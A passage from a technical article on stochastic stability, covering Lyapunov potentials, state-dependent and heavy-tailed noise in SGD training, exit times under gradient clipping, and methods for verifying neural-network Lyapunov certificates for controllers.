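Neither |x| nor x² falls on average here, but a small enough positive power of |x| does. The average stays constant when the exponent is about 0.68. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever leaving |x| ≤ 10 from a start at 1 is therefore at most 21 percent. It is also at least 15 percent, because |x| is never above 16 when the state first leaves the region.

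For a random factor A, the average of log|A| is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. If it is negative and some positive moment of |A| is finite, |x|^p falls on average for a small enough p, so every such system without additive noise has a suitable potential. The guarantee may be weak, however. With p = 0.1, for example, Ville's bound on the probability of leaving the safe region from a start at 1 is 79 percent.

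### The most likely state can move

If the noise is equally strong everywhere, a system that follows the slope of its potential downhill is most likely to be found at the bottom. Noise that depends on the state can change this. In one dimension, take

dx = −V′(x) dt + g(x) dB,

and let p(x) be the probability density once the distribution has settled. No probability then flows past any point, which means that

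V′·p + ½·(g²·p)′ = 0.

At a peak of p the slope p′ is zero, so V′ + ½·(g²)′ must be zero as well. The peaks of the distribution therefore lie at the minima of

V + ½·g²,

and these coincide with the minima of V only in special cases.

Let V = ½·x² and g = 3 − x, so the potential is lowest at x = 0 and the noise vanishes at x = 3. The most likely state is 1.5, halfway between them. The average of x is still zero because occasional long excursions to negative values offset the time spent on the positive side. Tripling the noise moves the most likely state to 2.7 and makes the variance infinite. Inferring the desired state from where the system spends most of its time would therefore give the wrong answer, as would taking the lowest point of V to be the typical state.

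Phillips, Lindner and Kantz (2024), in *The stabilizing role of multiplicative noise in non-confining potentials*, find the same effect in a large class of systems. As the noise gets stronger, the distribution concentrates around the states where the noise is weakest, and the system makes burst-like jumps between them. They describe the distribution by its highest point and its width at half that height because the mean and variance are often undefined.

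Noise can also split a distribution's single peak into two. With V = ½·x² and g² = 16/(1 + x²), the noise is strongest at the bottom of the potential and drives the system away from there, so the distribution has peaks at about −1.7 and 1.7. *Stochastic Effects in Physical Systems* calls such a change a noise-induced transition.

The size of the shift depends on the convention used to interpret the noise. Itô's convention uses the noise strength at the state before each small step, as SGD does. In the Stratonovich convention, which many physicists use, the peaks lie at the minima of V + ¼·g². Meng and colleagues' equation for the density follows a third convention, in which the peaks stay at the minima of V. This convention also makes the tail too heavy for SGD. In their one-dimensional model, the chance of being farther than r from the minimum should fall faster than they calculate, by an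 extra factor of about r².

In more than one dimension, noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can have similar effects even if it doesn't vary with the state. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) shows that, with such noise, the long-run distribution of the weights in linear regression generally follows a modified loss rather than the training loss. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) adds that the weights of deep networks often don't reach an ordinary equilibrium, because probability keeps circulating among the states. The training loss therefore doesn't reliably predict where SGD spends its time.

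### Random factors in neural-network training

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, connected SGD to Kesten's theorem. For linear regression with a single weight θ, one step has the form

θ(t+1) = (1 − a·h(t))·θ(t) + b(t),

where a is the learning rate and h(t) is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. With squared loss h is never negative, so the factor exceeds 1 in size only if a·h is above 2 and the step overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance. If the inputs can take arbitrarily large values, some batches will cause this, and Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that the long-run distribution of the weights is heavy-tailed. Smaller batches and more varied data make the tail heavier, and so, in general, does a higher learning rate.

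Hodgkinson and Mahoney's proof extends to many other training methods and to losses with several minima, where the tail of the weight's distribution lies between two power laws. In their simulations, random multiplicative factors let the weight jump between basins of the loss while staying close to the bottom of a basin between jumps. They regard this as useful exploration, but if one of the basins is the safe region, each jump from it to another basin is an exit.

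These theorems assume a constant learning rate and a run long enough for the distribution to settle. Developers usually lower the learning rate and stop after a finite time, so the far tail may never develop. A group led by Mert Gürbüzbalaban had analysed linear regression in detail a few days earlier. In *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Damek and Mentemeier (2024) later answered several questions that this analysis had left open.

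Random factors can also make training converge to the wrong point. At a *saddle point*, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the loss falls in some directions, so ordinary gradient descent moves away. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies saddles where the gradient noise also vanishes. Symmetries between neurons often create such saddles. Along a single direction, the distance from the saddle changes by a factor 1 − a·h at each step. SGD converges to the saddle exactly when E[log|1 − a·h|] is negative. Convergence here means that the probability of being more than any given distance away tends to zero.

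Suppose h is 0.5 for half of the batches and −0.6 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.05, so gradient descent on all the data would leave the saddle. At learning rate 1, SGD multiplies the distance to the saddle by 0.5 or 1.6, as in the earlier example, and converges to it. SGD escapes if the learning rate is below 1/3. Ziyin and colleagues prove that this attraction cannot be detected using moments of order one or higher, because for almost every starting point these moments do not converge at a saddle. They also note that convergence to such saddles can leave a network with less capacity than its size would allow.

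*Gradient clipping*, a common protection against extreme steps that shortens any gradient longer than a threshold, can fail when the noise scales with the state. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) gives an example with a single weight x and loss ½·x², whose true gradient is x. The computed gradient is −2·x with probability 90 percent and 28·x with probability 10 percent, so its average is correct. Far from the minimum, clipping shortens both values to the same length, so the one step in ten that goes toward the minimum no longer makes up for the nine that go away from it. If the weight starts at or above the threshold and the learning rate never exceeds 1, then with probability at least 2/3 the weight always stays at least half the threshold away from the minimum. Without clipping, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the weight by 1.02 or 0.72, and the weight converges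 to the minimum almost surely.

State-dependent noise can help, too, if it fades faster than the pull towards the minimum. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, prove this for linear classifiers on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. They use the cross-entropy loss L as the potential and define a stable set of low-loss weights in which L falls on average. Both the curvature and the noise shrink with L. From inside the stable set, the chance that the next step leaves it is at most of order

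exp(−b/(a·L^(3/2))),

where b is the batch size. As L falls, this chance quickly becomes tiny. If SGD does leave the set, it returns within a bounded number of steps with any chosen probability below 1. The bound on the return time applies only to this kind of loss and data.

Heavy tails in training may also have sources other than random factors. The 2026 review describes an ongoing debate in which some researchers model the gradient noise itself as heavy-tailed, while others attribute heavy tails in language models to the very uneven frequencies of words and word pieces in the training text.

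## What goes wrong when the noise has heavy tails?

Noise is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds r falls only as a power of r, roughly r^(−α). The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α means more extreme values. The tails of a normal distribution fall faster than any power. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tail index is 3, so when r is large, doubling it makes noise above r only about 8 times rarer.

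Suppose we apply each kind of noise in turn to the running example, x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t) with safe region |x| ≤ 10. We rescale the Student distribution so that both noises have variance 0.25.

| | Normal noise | Student t noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes smaller than 0.5 | 68 percent | 82 percent |
| Long-run average of x² | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Markov bound on being outside at a given late step | 1.3 percent | 1.3 percent |
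| Chance that one push exceeds 10 | About 6 in 10^89 | About 5 in 100,000 |
| Average wait for the first exit | About 4 × 10^17 steps | At most 19,000 steps |

For V = x², the mean-decrease condition and every bound derived from it depend on the noise only through its variance, so they are the same in both columns. The waiting times, however, differ by a factor of about 2 × 10^13.

The figure of 19,000 comes from the probability that a single push takes the system out of the safe region. This probability is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.000053, so the average wait is at most 1/0.000053 ≈ 19,000 steps.

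A short recording of the noise would give little warning of large pushes. Most Student pushes are smaller than typical normal ones, and a record of 1,000 steps has a 95 percent chance of containing no push above 10. If a push of some size never occurs in n independent steps, we can be 95 percent confident only that its probability per step is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that this probability is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million steps without such a push.

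### Climbing out and jumping out

Under normal noise, the probability of a sequence of pushes falls exponentially with the sum of their squares. That sum is 100 for a single push from 0 to 10 and 19 for the gradual climb described earlier. With variance 0.25, the exponent is −200 for the single push and −38 for the climb, so nearly all exits happen by gradual climbs.

Under Student noise, several smaller pushes are less likely to cause an exit than one large push. Two successive pushes of 5.26 in the same direction would also take the system from 0 to the edge. The chance of two successive pushes at least that large in the same direction is about 6 in 100 million, roughly 800 times lower than the chance of one push above 10.

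A stronger pull towards the centre delays exit much more under normal noise than under Student noise. If the coefficient in the running example drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the average time to exit rises to more than 10^66 steps under normal noise. Under Student noise it stays below 19,000 steps, because a single large push can carry the state out from the centre, and the pull does not reduce that push.

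The same contrast appears in continuous time. Let U be a landscape whose slope pulls the state downhill, and add Brownian noise of strength ε:

dx = −U′(x) dt + ε dB.

Let H be the height the state has to climb from the bottom of its basin to get out. For small ε, the average exit time grows like

exp(2·H/ε²).

Hendrik Kramers found this kind of law while studying chemical reactions, and Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell later developed the general theory. Halving ε raises the exponential to its fourth power, and doubling the depth H squares it.

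For heavy tails, *Lévy motion*, a random process that jumps, replaces Brownian motion. Suppose jumps larger than r arrive at a rate of (2/α)·r^(−α) per unit of time, with α below 2. The noise strength ε multiplies each jump, so a state at the centre of the region |x| ≤ a leaves when a jump exceeds a/ε. Such jumps arrive at a rate of (2/α)·(ε/a)^α, which makes the average wait

(α/2)·(a/ε)^α.

Peter Imkeller and Ilya Pavlyukevich proved in 2006 that this formula gives the correct average exit time for small ε if the landscape has a single minimum. The formula does not include the basin's depth. With α = 1.5, halving the noise or doubling the basin's width makes the average exit time only 2.8 times longer.

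In a Lyapunov argument, the value of V at the edge of the safe region usually reflects the depth of the potential well. Strengthening the inward pull makes V fall faster and gives a better certificate against small pushes, but it hardly changes the risk that a single large jump takes the system out of the region.

Jumps also land farther outside the region than exits under normal noise, which end just past the edge. When a Student push above 10 carries the state of the running example out of the region from its centre, the state lands 15 from the centre on average, and beyond 20 in one case out of eight. If damage increases with distance from the region, counting exits understates the difference between the two kinds of noise.

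Training proceeds in discrete steps, so applying a continuous-time result to it requires a further argument. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) shows that the exit-time distributions of the discrete and continuous processes approach each other as the step size shrinks. But the result requires the gradient to grow more slowly than the distance from the minimum, which excludes an ordinary quadratic loss.

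### Which potentials still work

If the noise w has tail index α, the average of |w|^p is finite for p below α and infinite for p above it. With Student noise of index 3, the potential x² has a finite average after one step, but x⁴ and e^(0.2·x²) have infinite averages. An engineer who measured the variance correctly but assumed normal noise would report the earlier bound from the exponential potential, about 1 in 75 million over 100 steps, when the true chance of leaving the safe region under Student noise is at least 1 in 190.

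If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and x² fails as well. Smaller powers still work. For p between 0 and 1, |a + b|^p is at most |a|^p + |b|^p, so

E[|x(t+1)|^p | x(t)] ≤ 0.9^p·|x(t)|^p + E[|w|^p].

The potential |x|^p therefore falls on average whenever |x|^p exceeds E[|w|^p]/(1 − 0.9^p), and the system keeps returning to states below that level. With p = ½, this covers Cauchy noise, which has tail index 1 and no mean.

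The Lyapunov function log(1 + |x|) works for every positive tail index α, so we do not have to know α. The average of log(1 + |w|) is finite for any power-law tail. Far from the centre, log(1 + |x|) changes by about log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 per step on average, which again proves that the state returns to a region around the centre.

These slowly growing potentials give much weaker bounds on the chance of exit. For example, if w has a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.01, half of all pushes are smaller than 0.01 but about 1 in 1,600 exceeds 10. The potential √|x| then rises by up to 0.141 per step on average and is only 3.16 at the edge, so the bound on the chance of leaving grows by 4.5 percentage points per step and reaches 100 percent after 23 steps.

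Capping the potential gives better bounds. Ville's inequality requires V to be at least c outside the region, but V does not have to be any larger there. We can therefore replace V by the smaller of V and c, which has a finite average under any noise. Starting from x = 0, the bounds on the chance of leaving within 100 steps are then as follows:

| Potential | Student t noise, variance 0.25 | Cauchy noise, scale 0.01 |
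|---|---|---|
| x² | 25 percent | No bound |
| x², capped at 100 | 24 percent | 13 percent |
| x⁴, capped at 10,000 | 2.8 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Lowest bound that could be true | 0.5 percent | 6.2 percent |

The last row is the chance that at least one of 100 pushes would be large enough to leave from the centre. No certificate can do better, and the mean-decrease condition itself shows why. Let p be the probability that the next push takes the system out from state x. V is at least c outside the region and never negative, so its average after the step is at least c·p. The condition with an allowed rise of k then requires

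V(x) + k ≥ c·p.

If V is zero at the centre, k must be at least c·p, so the bound over T steps, k·T/c, is at least p·T. A different potential changes only how close the bound gets to this limit. Lowering the limit requires a wider region, weaker noise or a restriction on how far a single step can go.

### Clipping

Gradient clipping limits the sum of the noise and the pull towards the centre, because an optimiser cannot separate them. Limiting the noise alone to size 1 would keep the system in the running example inside the safe region forever, by the worst-case argument for bounded disturbances. Suppose instead that the whole step, −0.1·x + w, is limited to size 4. A single push can no longer take the system from the centre out of the safe region, but three successive pushes above 4.8 in the same direction move it from 0 to 4, 8 and then 12, which is outside.

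Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, work out how long such exits take. Their update is

x(n+1) = x(n) + clip(−η·U′(x(n)) + η·Z(n+1)),

where η is the learning rate and the clip limits each step to length b. The noise Z has mean zero and a tail index α above 1. Its size and preferred directions may vary smoothly with the state, but α must be the same everywhere. The region must be bounded, and without noise every path in it must stay inside and run to the minimum.

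Let J be the smallest number of steps of length at most b that can take the state from the minimum out of the region, if it may also drift along the slope between these steps. In one dimension, J is the distance to the nearer edge divided by b, rounded up. For small η, the exit time then grows roughly as

η^(−(1 + J·(α − 1))).

We can recover the exponent by counting jumps. A jump of fixed size needs noise of order 1/η, which has a probability of order η^α at each step. The pull takes about 1/η steps to undo a jump, so each further jump has to arrive within that time. The chance of this is of order η^α/η = η^(α−1). One first jump and J − 1 further ones give an exit rate per step of order

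η^α · η^((J−1)·(α−1)) = η^(1 + J·(α−1)).

With α = 1.2 and η = 0.001, the exponent for J = 1 is 1.2, and the formula gives about 4,000 steps. For J = 3 the exponent is 1.6, and the formula gives about 63,000. A threshold that forces three jumps instead of one makes the exit take only 16 times as long, because with tails this heavy the second and third jumps come soon after the first. With α = 1.8, the same change would raise the exit time from about 250,000 steps to 16 billion.

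The formula leaves out a constant factor that can be very large. Wang and Rhee simulated a one-dimensional landscape in which the nearer edge of the basin is 0.64 from the minimum, with α = 1.2 and 20 runs for each setting. The average exit times followed the predicted powers of η and rose in stages as J increased. At b = 0.28 and η = 0.001, where J is 3, the formula without its constant gives 63,000 steps, but at least one run hit the limit of 50 million, so the average was at least 2.5 million. Much of the gap arises because they multiplied the noise by 0.1, which makes each large jump about 16 times rarer and three of them together about 4,000 times rarer.

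In several dimensions, J can be smaller than the distance from the minimum to the boundary divided by b, because between jumps the slope may carry the state towards the boundary, even though it eventually leads back to the minimum. That distance is then a misleading measure of safety, and one also has to examine the paths between jumps.

The theorem also keeps b fixed while η shrinks. Training code usually clips the gradient before multiplying it by the learning rate. With a gradient threshold of 1 and plain gradient descent at η = 0.001, no step is longer than 0.001, so covering a distance of 0.64 takes at least 640 steps. This minimum grows without limit as η shrinks, so the power law for a fixed J no longer describes the exit time.

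Clipping also changes where the system spends its time. In *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, Wang and Rhee (2025) prove that in a landscape with several basins, the clipped process spends almost all its time in those with the largest J when η is small. Without clipping, it keeps visiting all of them. They regard the effect of clipping as an advantage because models at wide minima often perform better on new data, and they propose deliberately adding heavy-tailed noise and then clipping it. But if the safe region is one of the narrower basins, the clipped system will spend almost all its time outside it when η is small.

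Clipping can also push training in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example where nine small gradients outweighed one large one. To reduce this bias, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, compute three independent estimates of the gradient and take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all three. They then clip only the difference between a fourth estimate and this median, and add the clipped difference to the median.

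The median of the three estimates is far off only if at least two of them are. The chance of this falls like r^(−2α), so the median has finite variance for every α above 1. If the noise in the running example were an estimation error that one could draw again, the median of three draws would exceed 10 in size about once in 240 million steps, compared with once in 19,000 for a single draw.

In a simulation with infinite-variance noise and 16 gradient estimates per step, ordinary averaging of the estimates diverged, while the method of Sahin and colleagues stayed close to the result with exact gradients. Their theorems concern how well a sampler's time-averaged distribution fits a target and do not bound the chance of leaving a region.

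### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

Until 2019, most analyses of stochastic gradient descent assumed normal noise because a gradient averages over many examples. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban proposed *α-stable* noise instead in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Sums of independent heavy-tailed variables with infinite variance converge to α-stable distributions, much as sums with finite variance converge to the normal distribution. The normal distribution is the α-stable distribution with α = 2.

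An extended version, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* by Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), reports tail indices of 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks of reasonable size. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates, and Şimşekli and colleagues took this as evidence against the assumption that the noise is normal. The extended version also corrects a histogram in the original that had combined noise from all stages of training. Combining periods of weak and strong noise can produce heavy tails even if the noise is normal at every moment.

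The estimates of the tail index have a similar problem. They use the fact that the sum of n independent α-stable numbers is n^(1/α) times as widely spread as a single one. Şimşekli and colleagues put the noise in all the network's parameters into one list, added up blocks of entries and compared the sizes of the sums and the single entries. This gives the tail index if all the entries are independent and have the same distribution, but parameters in a network differ greatly.

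Suppose the noise in every parameter is normal, but is 100 times stronger in 1 percent of them, spread evenly through the list. With blocks of 10,000 entries, the method returns a tail index of about 1.3, although the correct value is 2. Correlation between entries can also cause errors. If all n entries in a block are equal, their sum is n times each entry, and the method returns exactly 1. A larger batch reduces the noise in all parameters by about the same factor, so it corrects neither error. The estimate's insensitivity to batch size is therefore not evidence against normal noise.

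*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) tested how gradients vary across a model's parameters at a single iteration, and how they vary for a single parameter across iterations. Across parameters, the gradients followed a power law in 81.8 percent of iterations and a normal distribution in 0.3 percent. Across iterations, they followed a normal distribution for 66.8 percent of parameters and a power law for none. The paper attributes the heavy tails mainly to differences and correlations between parameters. Only variation over time can produce a sudden jump out of a region, so these results are evidence against applying the Lévy exit times to the models tested. They don't rule out rare jumps, because a limited number of iterations provides little evidence about the far tail.

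Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, argue that gradient noise has finite variance and looks heavy-tailed only when batches are too small for averaging to take effect. The first claim is hard to dispute for a finite training set, because at fixed weights there are only finitely many possible batches, so the noise is bounded and has finite variance. A power law can then hold only over a limited range of noise sizes. Its effect on the exit time depends on whether that range includes steps large enough to leave the region.

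The newest measurements are from language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in training nanoGPT, a small open-source model, on web text, and the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. The paper estimates the tail index with the methods of the 2019 work, so the same doubts apply to its estimates.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, estimated a separate index for each weight matrix in a language model with 287 million parameters. The indices were near 2 for the matrices in the attention layers and between 1.18 and 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. Estimates for a small convolutional network ranged from 1.12 to 1.25.

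Zhang and Lin also combine the entries of each matrix, and they call the result only a descriptive estimate for the combined values. Some values are near 2, so the method does not find heavy tails everywhere. However, each measurement on the language model used 32 batches, which is far too few to reveal a jump that happens once in thousands of steps. If the differences between matrices do reflect jumps over time, the heaviest tail matters most, because for independent Lévy noises with different indices, the smallest index determines the exit time when the noise is weak.

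The experiment by Sahin and colleagues comes closer to what an exit argument needs, because it compares whole batches at fixed weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, on science questions. Halfway through, they measured how far each batch's gradient was from the gradient on the full training set. The histogram of these distances resembled one drawn from a distribution with infinite variance. The average distance was also larger when the weights were farther from their final values. The evidence for occasional large errors rests only on the similarity of two histograms, and the batches contained only four examples, so the objection of Wu and colleagues applies.

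The evidence for heavy tails across parameters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for heavy tails over time. Neither shows how large the steps are, because that also depends on how the optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, the optimiser that Zhang and Lin study, fixes the length of each update to a weight matrix regardless of the size of the gradient, so even a gradient with infinite variance cannot cause a large step. Plain gradient descent without clipping passes every extreme value on to the weights. It can also produce heavy-tailed weights from noise without heavy tails, through the random factors described in the previous section.

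## How is a potential found and checked for a neural network?

The potentials in the earlier sections were short enough to check by hand. When a neural network controls the machine, the update rule contains hundreds or thousands of learned weights, and guessing a suitable V is impractical. Researchers therefore use *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), a method first used to generate software, which alternates between two programs. A learner proposes a potential, now usually a neural network itself, and a verifier searches for a state that violates the conditions. The verifier returns each such state, a *counterexample*, to the learner, and the loop ends when the verifier proves that none is left. This use of CEGIS assumes that the equations of motion are known.

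### The loop by hand

For the earlier update (x, y) → (0.5·x + 3·y, 0.5·y), the learner chooses the number p in V = x² + p·y².

1. The learner starts with p = 1. At (0, 1) the system moves to (3, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 9.25. For V to fall there, p must exceed 12.
2. The learner tries p = 13. At (2, 1) the system moves to (4, 0.5), and V rises from 17 to 19.25. For V to fall there, p must exceed 16.
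3. The learner tries p = 20. Each step now lowers V by 0.75·(x − 2·y)² + 3·y², which is positive everywhere except at zero, so no counterexample exists.

Each of the first two proposals could be rejected by finding one state where it failed, but accepting the third required showing that it worked for every state. Neural networks have no similarly convenient formula, so most of the effort goes into showing that a proposal works for every state.

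With a network as V, proposing means training. The loss adds up

max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ)

over sampled states x, where δ is a small margin. It is zero when V falls by at least δ at each of them. The same loss can train the controller, but training both from random weights often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first make the controller imitate a standard linear one, then train V alone, and only then train the two together. One of their designs also makes V positive by construction. It sets V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that never shrinks the distance between two states by more than a fixed factor. The verifier then only has to check the decrease.

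The learner can easily satisfy the decrease condition by making V so large that almost no state lies in the level set. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a term to the loss that rewards a large level set.

Finding counterexamples takes much less computation than proving that there are none. A common search starts from many random states and moves each in the direction that increases the violation fastest, returning it to the region under study whenever it leaves. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) adds 20 noisy copies of every counterexample to the training data, so that training corrects the violation around that point as well as at it. *Hyperlyve* (2026), an exact verifier for ReLU networks, returns many counterexamples per round,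 and the training procedure shifts each to the worst violation nearby before training on it.

### Why passing tests is not a proof

Suppose V rises only inside a cube whose sides are a tenth as long as those of the box under study. In two dimensions the cube fills 1 percent of the box, and a few hundred random tests will almost certainly hit it. In ten dimensions it fills one part in 10 billion, and a million random tests have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. The system may still enter the cube often, because its paths don't sample the box at random and may all pass through the same small region.

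Following the gradient finds violations far more efficiently than random sampling, but it can get stuck at a local maximum. A search that finds no violation therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

### The grid argument

A finite number of tests can become a proof if we know how fast the tested quantity changes between them. Let D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) be the change in V over one step. Suppose D has *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that |D(x) − D(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all states x and y in the box. Place grid points so that every state is within distance τ of one of them, and check that D(g) < −L·τ at every grid point g. For any state x with nearest grid point g,

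D(x) ≤ D(g) + L·|x − g| < −L·τ + L·τ = 0.

So V falls everywhere in the box, including between the grid points.

In the running example without noise, D(x) = −0.19·x², and its slope is at most 3.8 in size on |x| ≤ 10. With grid points 0.1 apart, τ is 0.05 and the required margin is 3.8 × 0.05 = 0.19. The test succeeds at grid points with |x| ≥ 1.1. Closer to zero, V still falls, but by too little to pass the test.

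With this margin, the test also correctly fails for the earlier example with the term 20·sin²(π·x), where V falls at every nonzero whole number but rises in between. The margin for a grid of whole numbers is above 1,000, while V falls by at most 19 at the grid points.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built a learning method on this argument. They calculate L from the constants of the separate parts:

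L = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V,

where L_V, L_f and L_π belong to the potential, the equations of motion and the controller. The first term limits how much V(f(x)) can change when x moves by one unit, and the second does the same for V(x). Adding the two is safe but wasteful, because V(f(x)) and V(x) usually rise and fall together. In the running example this way of counting gives 20·0.9 + 20 = 38, ten times the true constant, and the test then succeeds only beyond |x| ≈ 3.2.

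Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular speed, and a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The controller had two hidden layers of 32 units and started from a policy that was safe only in a small region. The method took measurements inside the region it had already certified, updated its model of the pendulum, and enlarged the region. After 50 measurements the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The guarantee was probabilistic because the model came from data. It was also weaker in the experiment than in the theorem, because they replaced the theoretical confidence intervals with narrower ones that hold for each state separately, not for all states at once.

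The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per axis, two variables need 10⁴ points and ten need 10²⁰. A computer that checks a billion points per second would take more than 3,000 years to check the ten-variable grid. The margin also grows with the number of variables, because a state can be half a grid spacing away from the nearest grid point along every axis.

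### Bounding whole cells at once

A verifier can bound D over a whole cell instead of testing points. In the running example, take the cell from 5 to 6. The new potential, 0.81·x², lies between 20.25 and 29.16 there, and the old one lies between 25 and 36. The largest rise these ranges allow is 29.16 − 25 = 4.16, so the bound does not rule out a rise. In fact, V falls by at least 4.75 throughout the cell. The bound is loose because it uses x = 6 for the new potential and x = 5 for the old one.

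If the cell is cut at 5.5, the same calculation shows that V falls by at least 0.49 in the left half and by at least 1.09 in the right half. *Branch-and-bound* repeats this process. It bounds D on a cell, discards the cell if the bound proves a decrease, and otherwise splits it. A cell from a to b passes here whenever 0.9·b is below a, so cells can be wide far from zero and need to be narrow only near it. Forty-four well-chosen cells cover the range from 0.1 to 10, whereas a uniform grid with L = 3.8 would need about 10,000 points. V does not fall at zero, so no cell that contains zero can pass, and verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of this resting point.

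*Bound propagation* makes the limits tighter by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the state. If x lies between 5 and 6, separate ranges for x and 0.9·x place their difference between −0.4 and 1.5. Treating both as linear functions of x gives 0.1·x, which lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a widely used verifier extends this to networks:

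1. It encloses every nonlinear unit between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output is at most 0.75·(z + 1) and at least α·z, for any α from 0 to 1.
2. It works backwards from the output to the state and substitutes these lines layer by layer. The result is one linear function that never exceeds V(x) − V(f(x)) in the cell.
3. It evaluates this linear function at the corner of the cell where it is lowest. If the value is positive, V falls throughout the cell.
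4. Otherwise it splits the cell, for instance along the axis where slope times width is largest, and starts again.

Splitting helps because a ReLU unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout a cell is linear there, so its enclosure is exact. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once. The program verifies the condition, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the system may or may not be stable.

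Other verifiers pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses mixed-integer programming, in which a yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU unit is active. Every undecided unit can double the number of cases. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal, a solver for formulas with real numbers, for its final check, with a tolerance of 0.0001. If dReal reports no violation, none exists, but because of the tolerance, a reported counterexample may be false and cause unnecessary retraining.

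### Certified controllers

The leading results for neural controllers since 2024 come from bound propagation. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the fast gradient search throughout training and runs the rigorous check only at the end. It requires only that at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall in the entire box and then took the largest level set inside it.

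The paper's example is two copies of the noise-free running example, (x, y) → (0.9·x, 0.9·y), in the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 with V = x² + y². The old condition certifies the disc of radius 1, which is 79 percent of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The difference mattered more for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Under the old condition, the gradient search kept finding counterexamples because the box included states from which V could not be made to fall.

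Shi and colleagues trained on the verifier's bounds, because a controller with no counterexamples can still be slow to verify if the bounds on it are loose. Their method splits the box into cells during training, computes a bound on the violation in each cell, and adjusts the weights to lower these bounds. It splits the difficult cells again as training proceeds, and the verifier then starts from the final set of cells.

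| System | State variables | Check time and certified volume, Yang and colleagues | Check time and certified volume, Shi and colleagues | Share of the box that Shi and colleagues certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 seconds, 239 | 1.8 seconds, 505 | 88 percent |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | — | 2.7 seconds, 1.35 | 8 percent |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours, 3.3 | 49 seconds, 54 | 1 percent |
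| Planar quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 hours, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 percent |

In the last row, the controller receives only six distance readings and has to estimate the quadrotor's position and speed. Four of the eight variables describe the quadrotor, and the other four are the errors in that estimate.

Comparing volumes in many dimensions can be misleading because volume changes much faster than width. A region with 0.1 percent of the volume of an eight-dimensional box can still be 43 percent as wide as the box along every axis. Similarly, the 164-fold increase in volume in the last row corresponds to an increase in width of about 1.9-fold.

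The final check for that system went through 2.7 billion cells, about as many as a grid with 15 points per axis. The check for the six-variable quadrotor went through 154 million, or about 23 per axis. Branch-and-bound needs far fewer cells than a grid with 100 points per axis, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which certifies controllers for six systems under bounded disturbances, also identifies this growth as the main obstacle to handling larger systems.

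A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Yang and colleagues found that the code of DITL, a 2023 method, had left parts of the box unchecked when it certified a six-variable model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft. With the error corrected, DITL's training no longer succeeded on that model. Shi and colleagues later certified a controller for the same model in 16 seconds.

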